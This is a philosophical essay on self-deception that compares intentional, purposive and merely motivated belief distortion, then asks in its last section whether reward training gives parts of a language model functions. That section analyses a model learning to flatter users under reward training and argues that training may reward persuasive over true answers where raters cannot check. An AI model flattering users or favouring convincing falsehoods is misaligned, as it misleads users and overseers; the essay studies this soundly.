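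Johnson and Fowler call this pure self-deception, since the bias does not deceive anyone else. But a man who saw himself accurately, and claimed the resource whenever his rival seemed less than 2 points stronger, would make the same claims as a man who overrated himself by 2 points and claimed it whenever he thought he was the stronger. The model fixes the rule for claiming and lets only self-assessment vary, so boldness can evolve only as a false belief. It therefore explains why bold behaviour could spread, but not why boldness should involve a false belief.

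Johnson and Fowler recognise that their overconfident individuals behave as if they were weighing up a risky choice. They suggest that overconfidence may get the same result with less effort than working out the risks. But the bolder rule doesn't need a long calculation either.

### Motivation and comfort

Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, replied to von Hippel and Trivers that self-deception is valuable enough to the individual to have evolved "as an end in itself". The boastful friend, for instance, might try harder because he thinks he is talented, and Sid might be able to get on with his work because he isn't miserable about Roz.

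Comfort alone is a poor explanation of self-deception. Pain usually has a use, and Van Leeuwen argued in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* (2007) that false information would probably do harm in the long run, however content it made someone. If Sid's misery would have sent him to look for someone else, believing that Roz loves him may do him more harm than good. But distress can last longer than is useful, and lasting stress can damage health. In a study of healthy adults, the psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues found that those who saw themselves in a flattering light had weaker cardiovascular responses to stress and lower resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. Correlations like these can't show which comes first, and Van Leeuwen thinks cheerfulness may produce the illusions.

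Pinker's objection to both motivation and comfort as benefits is that evolution could make the friend bolder without distorting an estimate that his other decisions also use. Pinker adds that selection acts only on what an organism does, not on how its mind gets there, so a false estimate has no advantage over a true one that leads to the same action. He wants someone to show why a timid rule with a false estimate would be a better design than a bold rule with a true one. Otherwise, he thinks, we are just making up a story to fit whatever people do.

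One reply is that evolution has to modify what is already there, so it can't produce every possible design. McKay and Dennett make this point about belief in gods, and it may also apply to self-confidence. But without independent evidence of what evolution couldn't do, the reply could explain away almost any bad design.

A better reply is that beliefs also have effects that don't depend on decisions. Van Leeuwen himself describes a quarterback who knows that his coach will be furious if he plays badly, and that worrying about this will make him play badly. He focuses on the little evidence that the coach is nice, persuades himself that the coach won't mind, and feels calmer. He has already decided to play, so a bolder rule for making decisions wouldn't calm him.

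Pinker could answer that selection should have weakened the connection between expecting anger and feeling nervous. But the quarterback also needs that connection to react to people who might really hurt him. Weakening it would affect his response to all of them, whereas a false belief about the coach affects only his dealings with the coach. Pinker's reason for not distorting an estimate that has several uses therefore also applies to the nervous response.

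This shows how a false belief could sometimes be the less damaging change, but not that selection ever favoured a mechanism for making such changes. The quarterback, who sets out to calm himself, may need only an intention and some control over his attention.

*Self-deception's adaptive value* replies directly to Van Leeuwen and defends the adaptive view with research on the winner effect, in which animals that have won one contest become more likely to win the next. If confidence helps a winner win again, perhaps unearned confidence can help too. But an animal that has just won has some reason to be confident. We have to assume that confidence works equally well without such a reason, as with the people in Munich who drew black balls.

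### The by-product case

When builders rest a dome on rounded arches, tapering triangular surfaces called spandrels appear between the arches. Nobody has to decide to include them. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used spandrels to argue that many traits of organisms are consequences of their overall structure. The chin, for instance, seems to result from the way the rest of the jaw is built. Van Leeuwen thinks self-deception is like this, and he identifies five features of the mind that can produce it together:

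1. People try to avoid discomfort, including anxiety.
2. They pay attention to some evidence and ignore the rest.
3. They are slow to give up beliefs on which many of their other beliefs depend.
4. They prefer a simpler picture of the world to a more complicated one.
5. They are aware, at least dimly, that some beliefs help to make themselves true.

His example is Bob, whose girlfriend is planning to leave him. Signs of this make Bob uneasy, so his attention moves to the few signs that all is well, and he comes to believe that the relationship will last. If he has long thought of the two of them as happy, admitting the truth would also force him to revise many other beliefs. The fifth feature has more to do with performance. Someone may need to believe that he can jump a ditch in order to jump it, but people go on to apply the same idea to lottery tickets, where belief can't affect the result.

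Each feature is useful. If we attended equally to everything, we would learn too little about what matters to us, and if we rebuilt our beliefs after every surprise, we would never finish. Selection could hardly have removed self-deception without damaging these abilities. Van Leeuwen guesses that self-deception does more harm than good, and that we have it because the benefits of the features that produce it outweigh that harm. Van Leeuwen later notes the irony that these features are themselves rational.

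He contrasts this with a mechanism that evolved specifically to deceive us. Such a mechanism would need to have more information than the rest of the mind, detect when a falsehood would help, and produce a suitable one. People also deceive themselves about their hairlines, their favourite team's prospects and global warming, often with no apparent benefit. General habits of thought explain this variety better than a single special purpose would.

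The argument works well against a single, purpose-built mechanism, but less well against the possibility that selection adjusted ordinary features of the mind. Suppose discomfort turned some of our ancestors' attention away from bad news more strongly than others', and these ancestors did better because they kept up their hopes. Misleading them could then have become a function of this stronger tendency, even though no new mechanism had appeared.

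The explanation of Bob's behavior also has a gap. Discomfort often makes people pay *more* attention to its source. A walker who is afraid of snakes, for example, looks harder at the grass. Bob's dislike of discomfort and his ability to direct his attention don't explain why he looks away instead. Perhaps he does so because he can do nothing about his girlfriend's plans, but then the by-product theory needs to explain how his mind registers this.

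Mercier traces confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already thinks, to the origins of reasoning. He and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly so that they could argue with one another. Someone who wants his group to camp by the river needs reasons for camping there, and those who disagree will supply the reasons against. His one-sidedness does little harm as long as others answer him, but when he reasons alone he may become surer of what he already thought.

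On this account, the function of the bias is to supply arguments for one's own side. The arguer's false belief is a by-product, because an argument can persuade other people whether or not he believes its conclusion. Trivers thinks the belief itself makes the arguer persuasive. The debaters who came to favour their assigned side fit either theory. We could test between the two by giving believers and unbelievers the same arguments to present and seeing whether the believers persuade more people. Mercier's theory also leaves a role for desire, since it can explain how Sid finds so many reasons to think that Roz loves him, but not why he took that side.

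### What would settle it

Researchers would first have to show that a bias distorts belief and doesn't merely make people bolder or more careful. Offering people bets in which both kinds of error lose the same amount would help.

Researchers could test whether the distortion follows people's desires or the benefits of being wrong. In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfidence turns into underconfidence when the harm from fighting is too great relative to the value of the prize. People presumably want to be strong in either case, so if self-deception is a by-product of desire, they should keep overestimating their strength. If they sincerely underestimated it when fights were dangerous, that would support the view that the bias was selected for. They might also have learned to do this from experience, so it would help to find the same pattern in people who had never had the chance to learn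 it.

Twin studies could show whether people inherit a tendency to deceive themselves separately from the ordinary features on Van Leeuwen's list. If the tendency always varied with those features, selection would have had little opportunity to favour it for its own effects. If it varied independently, selection could have acted on it, though researchers would still need evidence that it had.

Van Leeuwen allows for a third possibility, that self-deception began as a by-product and then survived because it was beneficial. On the selected-effects theory, this could give self-deception a function, provided that selection preserved it. A by-product does not gain a function this way if it lasts only because it is harmless or because removing it would damage something else.

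If self-deception is purely a by-product, nothing that people inherit has the function of misleading them. Under Smith's definition, Bob would then not be self-deceived, and nor would most of the people whom philosophers have used as examples. Smith could accept this and say that self-deception is much rarer than anyone supposed. But that would be like defining a chin as a part of the face that selection favoured for its own sake, and concluding that nobody has one. Krstić would have to exclude the same cases, although he could still include people who deceive themselves on purpose.

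Both philosophers could still appeal to functions that people acquire by learning. Even if the young Sid used only Van Leeuwen's five features when he first explained away a snub, the habit could have acquired the function of misleading him by the time he met Roz. Whether he was deceiving himself would then depend on how he had come to make excuses for people. Another student who believed the same thing about Roz on the same evidence, but had never made such an excuse before, would not be self-deceived.

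## The line between intended, purposive and merely motivated distortion

Sid might have deliberately caused his false belief about Roz, something in him might have the function of producing such beliefs, or his longing might simply have biased his judgment. Two boundaries separate these possibilities, and people who write about self-deception often confuse them.

Sid's distortion is intended if a goal he has now, such as believing that Roz loves him, guides his choice of means. It is purposive, rather than merely motivated, if it comes from a mechanism that exists because it misled people, or because it misled Sid himself on earlier occasions. The same false belief can be both intended and purposive, because the first test concerns his present psychology and the second concerns the mechanism's origins.

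### Intention and natural selection

The two boundaries became confused in David Livingstone Smith's exchange with von Hippel and Trivers. In *Aiming at self-deception*, a 2011 commentary on their article, Smith argued that they treated self-deception as biased handling of information, much as Mele does, but also wanted it to have a purpose. He thought they could have both if the purpose was biological. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that self-deception is intentional, but explained this by natural selection.

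Their explanation supports Smith's description better than their own. Natural selection can give something a purpose that nobody has in mind, as it did with the orchid's flower. Even when selection works by shaping what people want, their goals needn't match the reason it favoured those wants. People enjoy sex because ancestors who enjoyed it left more descendants, but a couple using contraception don't intend to have any. Likewise, even if self-deception spread because it made people persuasive, a self-deceiver needn't intend to persuade anyone, or to believe anything in particular.

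Von Hippel and Trivers could say that selection gave us the ability to form unconscious intentions to deceive ourselves. That may be true, but they would then need evidence of the intentions as well as of the selection, since either could exist without the other.

An experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, which Mele discusses, comes close to providing evidence of such intentions. They asked people to keep a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear. Before a second attempt, they told some people that greater tolerance indicated a healthy heart and others that lower tolerance did. People tended to shift their tolerance in the direction they had been told was healthy, and most denied having tried to.

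People changed their behavior in different directions depending on what they had heard, and so on which result they thought would be reassuring. A reflex would not have done this, so something that represented a goal seems to have guided them. But the goal need only have been a reassuring result. They also falsely believed that they hadn't tried to get it, and nothing in the experiment shows that they aimed at that belief.

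Quattrone and Tversky thought that these people also believed, without being aware of it, that they *had* tried. Mele sees no need for the extra belief. He imagines a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, but sincerely thinks she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. She can act on her desire for their love without believing, at any level, that she is doing so. He seems right, so the experiment is good evidence that people can pursue a goal unknowingly, but not that they intend to deceive themselves.

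Funkhouser and the philosopher David Barrett go further, drawing on research into unconscious goals to argue that self-deceivers follow unconscious but flexible strategies while keeping enough hold on the truth to know what to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of this sort of behavior. Ellen says she is doing well in biology, but she never looks at her test results, rushes off when her teacher tries to talk to her, and ignores an email headed "your class performance". These evasions have little in common except that each keeps her from learning her grades, which is easy to explain if that is her goal and she already suspects how bad they are.

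Doody doubts that the research on unconscious goals applies to self-deception. The research certainly leaves a gap, because people might be able to pursue a good result unconsciously but not a false belief. Flexibility isn't enough to show an intention, either. The immune system makes antibodies against microbes our ancestors never met, yet it represents no goal. A simpler explanation of Ellen's behavior might be that she dreads anything to do with her grades and avoids each such thing as it comes up.

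We could learn more by seeing whether she plans ahead. Suppose she moved to a seat by the door, where she could hardly see the board, so that she could leave before the teacher handed back the tests. She would have chosen the seat as a means of avoiding her grades. Dread alone wouldn't drive her to it, because the seat isn't a reminder of her grades.

Even so, her goal might be to avoid bad news rather than to believe that she is doing well. Martin (1997), in *Self-deceiving intentions*, argues that many ordinary cases centre on modest intentions like this, such as avoiding a painful topic, and that they are not paradoxical. Mele describes a similar case. Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father died some months ago, lingers over photographs of the two of them playing happily and avoids memories of how he often left her behind to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, falsely, that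 he cared for her more than for anyone else.

Beth intends to look at the photographs. Her false belief is intended only if she looks at them *in order to* believe that he loved her most. If she looks because it comforts her, she intentionally does something that distorts her belief, but she doesn't intend the distortion, just as a man who drinks to be sociable doesn't intend the headache it gives him.

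### Tropisms and invisible hands

Beth's belief could have a purpose even if she didn't intend it. Several philosophers who deny that self-deception is intentional have described it as if it had a purpose, and it isn't always clear whether they mean this literally.

In 1988 Mark Johnston proposed that self-deception results from *mental tropisms*. In plants, a tropism is a tendency to grow towards or away from something, as a seedling bends towards light. The seedling has no reasons for bending, but its bending is no coincidence either. Johnston thought that anxiety could lead to a comforting belief in much the same way, without the person intending to form it.

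The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates accounts of this kind with Allison, who believes, against the evidence, that her daughter has no learning difficulties. The belief might reduce her anxiety, and the encyclopedia says this function, rather than an intention, explains her bias. But the calm comes after the belief, so this explanation works only if she is prone to such beliefs because they calmed her or her ancestors in the past. If they did so by being misleading, her distortion is purposive.

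Seedlings bend towards light because earlier seedlings that did so grew better. Calling a mental process a tropism suggests that it has a similar history, but someone still has to show that it does. Until then, Johnston's tropisms could be either purposive or merely motivated.

Galeotti (2012), in *Self-Deception: Intentional Plan or Mental Event?*, compares self-deception with money. According to a familiar economic explanation, nobody designed money. Traders accepted goods that they expected others to accept, until everyone was using the same ones. This is an "invisible hand" explanation, in which people pursuing their own ends produce something useful that none of them planned.

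On her account, a self-deceiver takes a series of steps, each of them intentional and most of them reasonable. For example, Allison is alarmed by her daughter's school report and wonders whether there is another explanation. She remembers that her daughter enjoys stories at home, and concludes that the teacher must be at fault. Her one clear error is to stop thinking as soon as she finds an explanation that suits her, and then to cling to it. She ends up with a false belief she never aimed at, though it gives her some peace.

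This account fits how argumentative self-deceivers can be. Galeotti cites experiments by Wentura and Greve on people who thought of themselves as cultivated. When they did badly on a history test, they decided that being cultivated had less to do with knowing history, or that the test was a poor measure of it. They made up an argument, even if it wasn't a good one, and that seems more like something they did than something that happened to them.

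But the peace Allison gains doesn't give her false belief a purpose. Galeotti herself warns against explaining social institutions by the purposes they happen to serve, and the same warning applies to beliefs. Allison's distortion is purposive only if she stops thinking at such moments because stopping has benefited her or other people by misleading them. The invisible-hand account doesn't require this. She might go through the same steps each time because she is worried. In that case her distortion would be merely motivated, even if it was convenient.

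### Cheap errors

The process Mele describes has a purpose, but apparently not the purpose of misleading anyone. He takes from Friedrich, Trope and Liberman the theory that people test hypotheses in a way that avoids the errors they would consider worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and hopes its maker doesn't exploit farmers.

A simple version of the theory says how confident Josh must be before he should accept that the chocolate is untainted:

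required confidence = cost of wrongly trusting / (cost of wrongly trusting + cost of wrongly suspecting)

Suppose that he would lose 4 units by wrongly giving up the chocolate, and only 1 by wrongly trusting its maker. He should then accept that it is untainted if he is more than 1/5, or 20 per cent, confident. Now suppose that he works for a fair-trade organisation and would lose his credibility if he were caught eating tainted chocolate. If he would now lose 16 units by wrongly trusting the maker, he needs to be more than 16/20, or 80 per cent, confident, even though his wish that the chocolate be untainted is just as strong as before.

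Josh doesn't need to do this calculation, and a low threshold can't be the whole explanation. If he is only 30 per cent confident that the chocolate is untainted, he may act as if it were without believing it, just as a walker may run from a stick without believing it is a snake. To produce a false belief, the consequences of error must change how he handles evidence. For example, he might check every claim in a newspaper report about exploited farmers but accept the maker's denial after one reading.

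Krstić denies that this is self-deception, because misleading people is not the function of the process. That seems right as long as the false belief is only an error that Josh can tolerate. An insurer that doesn't investigate small claims will pay some fraudulent ones, but that isn't why it adopted the policy.

The answer is less clear if Josh's error benefits him. Suppose he used to check such things carefully, but became careless because the resulting false beliefs let him enjoy his food. His carelessness would now persist partly because it misleads him, so misleading him could have become its function. The same lax standards can therefore be merely motivated in one person and purposive in another, depending on whether the false beliefs were an unwanted side effect or the reason the standards stayed lax.

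### Krstić's two verdicts on Sid

When criticising Mele, Krstić calls Sid mistaken, rather than self-deceived, in believing that Roz loves him. He argues that Sid's desire explains why he holds this belief, but that the belief is false because Sid reasons badly. But when Krstić applies his own definition, he calls Sid self-deceived, because the function of Sid's rationalisations is to mislead.

These verdicts don't contradict each other, because the second depends on a claim about function that Mele's description doesn't include. Sid has the same desire, hears the same refusals and makes the same excuses whether or not that claim is true, so we could know everything that goes through his head and still not know which verdict to accept.

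To tell whether Sid's belief is a mistake or a purposive distortion, we have to ask what excuses like his did in the past, and whether he makes them because they had those effects. Asking what makes the belief false can't settle this. Even if Sid has a mechanism whose function is to produce comforting beliefs against the evidence, it explains why he believes that Roz loves him, but the belief is still false only because she doesn't.

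Krstić treats it as largely uncontroversial that rationalisations are designed to mislead. This may seem more obvious than it is because we tend to use the word "rationalisation" only for excuses we already distrust. Mercier (2011) is among those who dispute it. In *Self-deception: Adaptation or by-product?*, he attributes the biases that von Hippel and Trivers discuss to our tendency to think well of ourselves, the one-sidedness of reasoning and our lack of access to our unconscious minds. On his view, self-deception isn't the purpose of these biases. If this is true of Sid, Krstić's first verdict is correct.

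### Why desire biases belief only sometimes

People want many things to be true without coming to believe them. In *Self-deception and Selectivity*, Bermúdez (2017) restates the selectivity problem, an objection he first raised in the 1990s. If a desire is enough to bias belief, it should do so far more often than it does. He thinks only an intention to believe something can explain why a person is biased about one matter and not another.

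Galeotti describes an example from the philosopher William Talbott. A driver notices that his brakes aren't working well. Believing that they were fine would calm him at once, but he stops the car, calls a garage and waits. If people had a tropism towards whatever made them less anxious, Talbott argues, the driver would have kept going.

Mele can explain the driver's case by the harm a mistake could do, since wrongly trusting the brakes could kill him. He gives a similar explanation for the case of Gideon, a CIA agent accused of treason. Gideon's parents and colleagues see the same evidence and all want him to be innocent, but his colleagues conclude that he is guilty, while his parents still believe he is innocent. Mele argues that they differ because trusting a traitor would harm the colleagues more. Galeotti objects that Mele now needs a theory of which desires bias people, and when, which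 makes his account less simple than it seemed.

Mele also has a general argument against using intentions to solve the problem. He imagines Don, an academic who badly wants his article to be ready for publication but keeps finding faults in it and works on it for another week. When a journal rejects it, Don wants just as badly to believe that the referees were wrong, and this time he deceives himself. An intentionalist may say that Don formed an intention to deceive himself only on the second occasion. Mele replies that something must have been different then to make him form it, and that this difference might have biased him without any intention. For example, Don may have dreaded submitting a bad article but not much minded being unfair to the referees.

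Marko Jurjako turned this point into a dilemma for intentionalists. We often want to believe something without forming an intention to believe it, so intentionalists must explain why we form one in some cases and not others. It could happen by chance, which explains nothing. Or it could result from a conscious decision, but ordinary self-deceivers don't seem to make one. Bermúdez answers that intentions can also come from how a person frames a situation. A husband may see believing in his wife as an act of loyalty, and as part of being the man he wants to be. He then forms the intention to believe that she is faithful without deliberating.

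People probably do think about their beliefs in this way, but that doesn't answer Mele. A husband who sees trust as loyalty may feel disloyal whenever he considers the evidence, and so stop considering it. His framing of the situation would then bias him without any intention on his part.

Bermúdez still fairly objects that two people can have the same desire and stand to lose as much, yet only one of them deceives himself. Some of his opponents accept this and say we can't expect a complete explanation of each case, because so many things affect what people believe.

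Galeotti thinks people are most likely to deceive themselves when they are very distressed and can't change the facts, because accuracy is then of little use to them. The driver can get his brakes repaired, so he stays accurate. This is a sensible addition to Mele's account, but it fits Allison less well, since she could get help for her daughter if she faced the truth. Galeotti says that when someone is very distressed and an error would also have serious consequences, the outcome depends on how well that person copes with stress.

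Functional accounts can answer that a mechanism for misleading its owner might work only in situations where misleading him used to be beneficial. Ancestors who reassured themselves about immediate dangers would not have survived long, so such a mechanism should not mislead the driver. But unless we know the history independently, we can't use this to predict whether Sid will be biased tomorrow. Trivers's theory does better because it predicts more bias before an audience, a result found in the Munich experiment, though Sid seems to have no one to persuade except himself.

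So the selectivity problem doesn't favour any of these accounts. Each has to explain which circumstances make people biased, and the same circumstances could trigger an intention, a selected mechanism or an ordinary bias.

### A duplicate without a history

Suppose some particles come together by chance to form an exact copy of Sid. The copy seems to remember Roz and is as sure as Sid that she loves him. But nothing in him has a history, so nothing in him has the function of misleading. On Smith's definition, then, the copy is not deceiving himself, even if Sid is.

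Robert Audi would reject this conclusion. In a commentary printed with Mele's article, he says that self-deception "is not a historical concept". He writes that if he is self-deceived, so is a perfect replica of him at the moment of its creation. For Audi, self-deception depends on the state a person is in, which typically involves sincerely saying one thing while knowing at some level that it isn't true.

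As Audi states it, the objection applies to more than functional accounts. When the duplicate first appears, he hasn't yet treated any evidence in a biased way, so he doesn't meet Mele's conditions. He also hasn't formed and carried out an intention, so most intentionalists couldn't call him self-deceived either. These accounts also depend on the past, though on a much shorter stretch of it.

The objection becomes stronger if we suppose that, a week later, the duplicate asks Roz out, she refuses, and he decides that she is playing hard to get. He has now misread evidence because of what he wants, just as Sid did. Mele can treat the two men alike, but Smith still can't.

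Smith could accept this, since we often classify things by their origin. A forged banknote is a forgery even if nobody can tell it from a real one. If Smith, like Millikan, is describing a phenomenon rather than the meaning of a word, his theory need not match our intuitions about an event that will never happen.

But the origin of a banknote matters, because a central bank will honour only the notes it issued. It is harder to say what depends on the origin of Sid's excuses. Whatever would change Sid's mind would also change his duplicate's, so a psychologist can ignore the second boundary when predicting what either man will do. She can't ignore it when explaining why so many people make excuses like Sid's. There is no reason why the duplicate is as he is, but a tendency that millions of people share needs an explanation.

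The difference between the men might also fade. If the duplicate keeps making his excuses because they relieve him by misleading him, then on Garson's theory the habit will acquire the function of misleading him.

A more radical reply is that the duplicate doesn't share Sid's psychology. Some philosophers think that what a mental state is about depends on its function, and on their view the duplicate, at least at first, has no beliefs about Roz or anything else. This reply is a problem for anyone who wants to draw the first boundary without reference to history, because if the duplicate's mental states aren't about anything, he can't represent a goal and so can't intend anything.

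### Would every bias count?

The second boundary could also be too loose, because someone could invent a function for almost any inherited bias and so count it as purposive. For example, people give too much weight to vivid information, and someone could claim that the function of this habit is to make us underrate dull facts.

To resist this, we can ask whether the error itself produced the benefit. Attending to vivid things presumably helped our ancestors because vivid things, such as a nearby fire, often mattered. They would have done at least as well if they had attended to the fire without misjudging dull facts, so their errors don't explain why the habit spread. Overconfidence passes the test if Trivers is right, because the false belief itself makes a boaster convincing.

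This test is principled but hard to apply, because it depends on facts about our ancestors, and plausible stories about them are much easier to find than evidence. It may also count biases that aren't self-deception in any ordinary sense, such as hearing an approaching sound as closer than it is. Krstić's requirement of a desire, emotion, interest or strategy excludes these biases, but it has nothing to do with selection.

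Where the boundary falls also depends on the theory of function. If Fagerberg and Garson are right that functions are proximal, meaning that only a trait's immediate effects count, hardly any single bias would have the function of misleading, but many more could if later effects also count. Two philosophers could therefore agree about everything that happened to our ancestors and still disagree about how much of our distortion is purposive.

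### Four cases

Four cases show where the accounts disagree. Ike writes a false entry in his diary so that he will believe it later. Sid is as Mele describes him, and we don't know how he came to make excuses. We assume the boastful friend has a bias that selection favoured because it misled people like him. Bob, who can't see that his girlfriend is about to leave him, is biased only by the ordinary features of the mind on Van Leeuwen's list.

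| Case | Intentionalist account | Deflationary account | Smith's definition | Krstić's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ike (planned) | Self-deceived, though Davidson would not call it a pure case | Self-deceived, but not in the ordinary way | Not self-deceived, unless his intention counts as a trait with the purpose of misleading him | Self-deceived |
| Sid (history unknown) | Self-deceived only if he has a hidden intention | Self-deceived | Depends on whether something in him has the function of misleading him | Mistaken, or self-deceived if his excuses have the function of misleading |
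| The friend (selected mechanism) | Not self-deceived without an intention | Self-deceived, if desire biases him against the evidence | Self-deceived, if the mechanism corrupts a component that tracks his ability | Self-deceived, if a desire, emotion, interest or strategy sets the mechanism off |
| Bob (by-product) | Not self-deceived without an intention | Self-deceived | Not self-deceived | Not self-deceived |

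Intentionalists use only the first boundary, and Smith relies mainly on the second. Krstić uses both, since either an intention or a history of selection can give an action the function of misleading. Deflationists need neither boundary to decide who is self-deceived. They can accept that the friend's bias has a purpose and Bob's does not, and regard this as a fact about where self-deception comes from, not what it is.

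The first boundary is reasonably principled. Whether a goal guides someone's behavior is a fact about them now, and we can investigate it by changing which actions would serve the goal, as Quattrone and Tversky did. Some cases will be unclear, particularly when people intend each step but not the result. But many questions about intention are unclear in the same way, and we don't usually conclude that intentions don't exist.

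The second boundary, between purposive and merely motivated distortion, is also principled, because it matters whether a bias persisted by misleading people or in spite of misleading them. But its exact location depends on unsettled questions, such as which effects can be functions and whether it is enough that a bias pushes belief beyond the evidence. Even if those questions were settled, we couldn't tell which side Sid falls on by examining him alone, because the answer depends on the bias's history. To say that Sid is deceiving himself, and not just biased by his hopes, is to claim either that he has a hidden intention or that the bias behind his excuses persisted by misleading people. There is currently little evidence for either claim.

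## Whether training gives parts of a model a purpose

Nobody can go back and check why excuses like Sid's became common. A language model's past is easier to study, because developers can save a copy of the model at every stage of training and record which answers earned which scores. If reward training can give parts of a model functions, we may be able to use these records to find out how a part got its function.

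The selected-effects theory requires that there be variants, that only some of them have a certain effect, and that those variants be retained because of that effect. Reward training seems to meet all three conditions. A model gives different answers to the same question because the software running it picks each word partly at random. Some answers score higher than others, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

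Another way of using scores shows why the last step matters. Instead of training the model further, a developer can have it write several answers to each question and show the user only the highest-scoring one. Suppose the model flatters half the time and flattery always scores higher. With four answers to choose from, at least one will flatter in 15 cases out of 16, so users will see flattery that often. Reward training would change the model, but this method leaves it flattering half the time, and nothing in it exists because flattery scored well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses both methods and finds that each favours whatever is overrepresented among high-scoring answers. (RLHF is reward training based on human preferences, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.)

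### A choice between two answers

Suppose a user shows a model a bad poem, and the model can give only two answers, an accurate one and a flattering one. It gives the flattering answer with probability p, which starts at 0.5. The flattering answer earns d = 0.3 more reward than the accurate one.

The simplest kind of reward training, the plain policy gradient, shifts each adjustable number in proportion to how much the shift would raise the average reward. Let the model have one adjustable number for each answer, f for flattery and a for accuracy, with

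p = eᶠ / (eᶠ + eᵃ)

so that raising f makes flattery more likely. A small increase in f raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and a small increase in a lowers p by the same amount. Since the average reward rises by d for each unit of p, the program raises f at the rate p(1 − p)d and lowers a at the same rate. The gap between f and a therefore widens at 2p(1 − p)d. Multiplying by p(1 − p) again turns this into a change in probability:

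rate of change of p = 2[p(1 − p)]²d

At the start this is 2 × 0.0625 × 0.3, or 0.0375.

Biologists have a similar formula, the replicator equation, in which a variant's share of the population grows at a rate equal to that share times the variant's advantage over the average. If a share p of a population has a trait worth d more than the alternative, its advantage over the average is (1 − p)d, so

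rate of change of p = p(1 − p)d

With the same numbers, this is 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out the same resemblance for any number of options. It adds that the natural gradient gives the replicator equation exactly, because it measures the size of each step by how much the probabilities change, rather than numbers like f and a. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives a training method from this match.

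The difference between 0.0375 and 0.075 means little by itself, because a developer could double the first figure by doubling the size of the training steps. But the ratio between the two rates grows as flattery becomes rarer. If the model flatters once in a hundred answers, the replicator equation gives a rate of about 0.003 and the plain policy gradient about 0.00006, which is 50 times slower instead of twice as slow. If the model never flatters, both rates are zero, because training can't reward an answer that the model never gives.

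The likeness shows that flattery can spread through a model, as stripes spread through a herd, because it does better than the average alternative, but it doesn't show that flattery has a function. If soft rocks on a beach lose a larger fixed fraction of their mass each year than hard rocks do, the hard rocks' share of the total mass follows the replicator equation exactly, yet their hardness has no function. The plain policy gradient departs from the equation, but this matters little because the conditions for having a function don't specify a speed. The equation also doesn't show what about the flattering answers earned the extra 0.3.

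### Functions from feedback

Several philosophers who write about artificial networks rely on an account that Shea developed mainly for brains in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). On his account, a system's output is a *task function* if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and if it has the right sort of origin. That origin can be natural selection, learning from feedback, an organism's own survival, or a designer's intention.

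In one of Shea's examples, a person learns to touch a circle on a screen because it earns points. Touching the circle becomes a function of hers no matter why points motivate her. Even a rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain acquires a function this way, although the stimulation does nothing for its survival. So flattery could have a function in a model without benefiting the model. An accidental reward does not create a function, however. If a tired rater gave one terrible answer full marks, the weights might shift slightly towards such answers, but the answer would not gain a function unless there was some systematic reason for the high mark.

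Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) applies this approach to machine learning and extends it from outputs to the features that produce them. Butlin discusses AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels photographs. A picture of a panda produces a certain pattern of activity in AlexNet, and training tended to preserve combinations of weights that led from this pattern to the label "panda". On Butlin's account, a feature's function is to bring about the effect that caused training to preserve it.

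Butlin distinguishes functions from goals. He thinks a system has goals only if its training was sensitive to how each output affects later inputs, and through them later rewards. A program that learns a video game this way may make a move that scores nothing now but leads to a high score later. In the poem example, the model gives one answer and gets one reward, and the answer doesn't affect any later input or reward. On Butlin's account, this training could give flattery a function, but it couldn't give the model a goal.

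*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) says that the function of an arrangement of weights is its role in reducing the error score during training. This is correct but too general, because every useful arrangement helps reduce the error score, just as every organ helps keep an animal alive. To learn whether a part of a model has the function of misleading, we need to know what that part contributed.

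Language models also raise the question of whether their functions concern the world or only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, say that a model's proximate function is to predict the next piece of text, but that it can also have ultimate functions that depend on facts. When developers tell raters to prefer truthful answers, training depends partly on whether the model's answers match the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of making true statements. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates the difference. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people hadn't heard and went on writing "Warsaw". A model that answered "Warsaw" would still succeed if its task was to predict text, but would fail if its task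 was to name the capital.

Smith's definition of self-deception requires a tracking component, and if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, reward training may be able to supply one. But raters can reward only what seems true to them, so on questions they can't check, training favours convincing answers whether or not they are true. The same training could therefore give a model the function of being accurate on questions raters can check and of merely being persuasive on questions they can't.

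Most of these writers define a trait's function by past selection, but the philosopher Rosa Cao describes a related proposal that defines it by what the trait is under selection pressure to do now. Developers often stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it. When they stop, the model's flattery would seem to lose its function under this proposal, but it keeps that function under the historical theory.

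### One model or many?

Natural selection acts on many zebras, while reward training adjusts a single set of weights. This difference seems serious because Garson's definition requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. If training has no such population, it can't create functions under his theory.

The possible answers to a question might serve as the population. They compete in a way, because their probabilities must add up to 1, so flattering answers can become more likely only if accurate ones become less likely. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Bloembergen and colleagues with describing an equivalence between one learner's probabilities and the shares of different types in a population. But this mathematical equivalence doesn't make the probabilities individuals. The answers the model writes during training are individuals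 of a sort, but none of them lasts, because each is no longer needed once it has a score.

The network's internal patterns are another candidate. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) observes that a large network begins with random weights, and therefore a great variety of patterns. Training then strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest. This is close to Garson's example of synapses competing within a brain. The comparison is imperfect because training changes the weights rather than simply keeping some and discarding others. It may therefore be hard to say that a pattern at the end is the same one as at the beginning.

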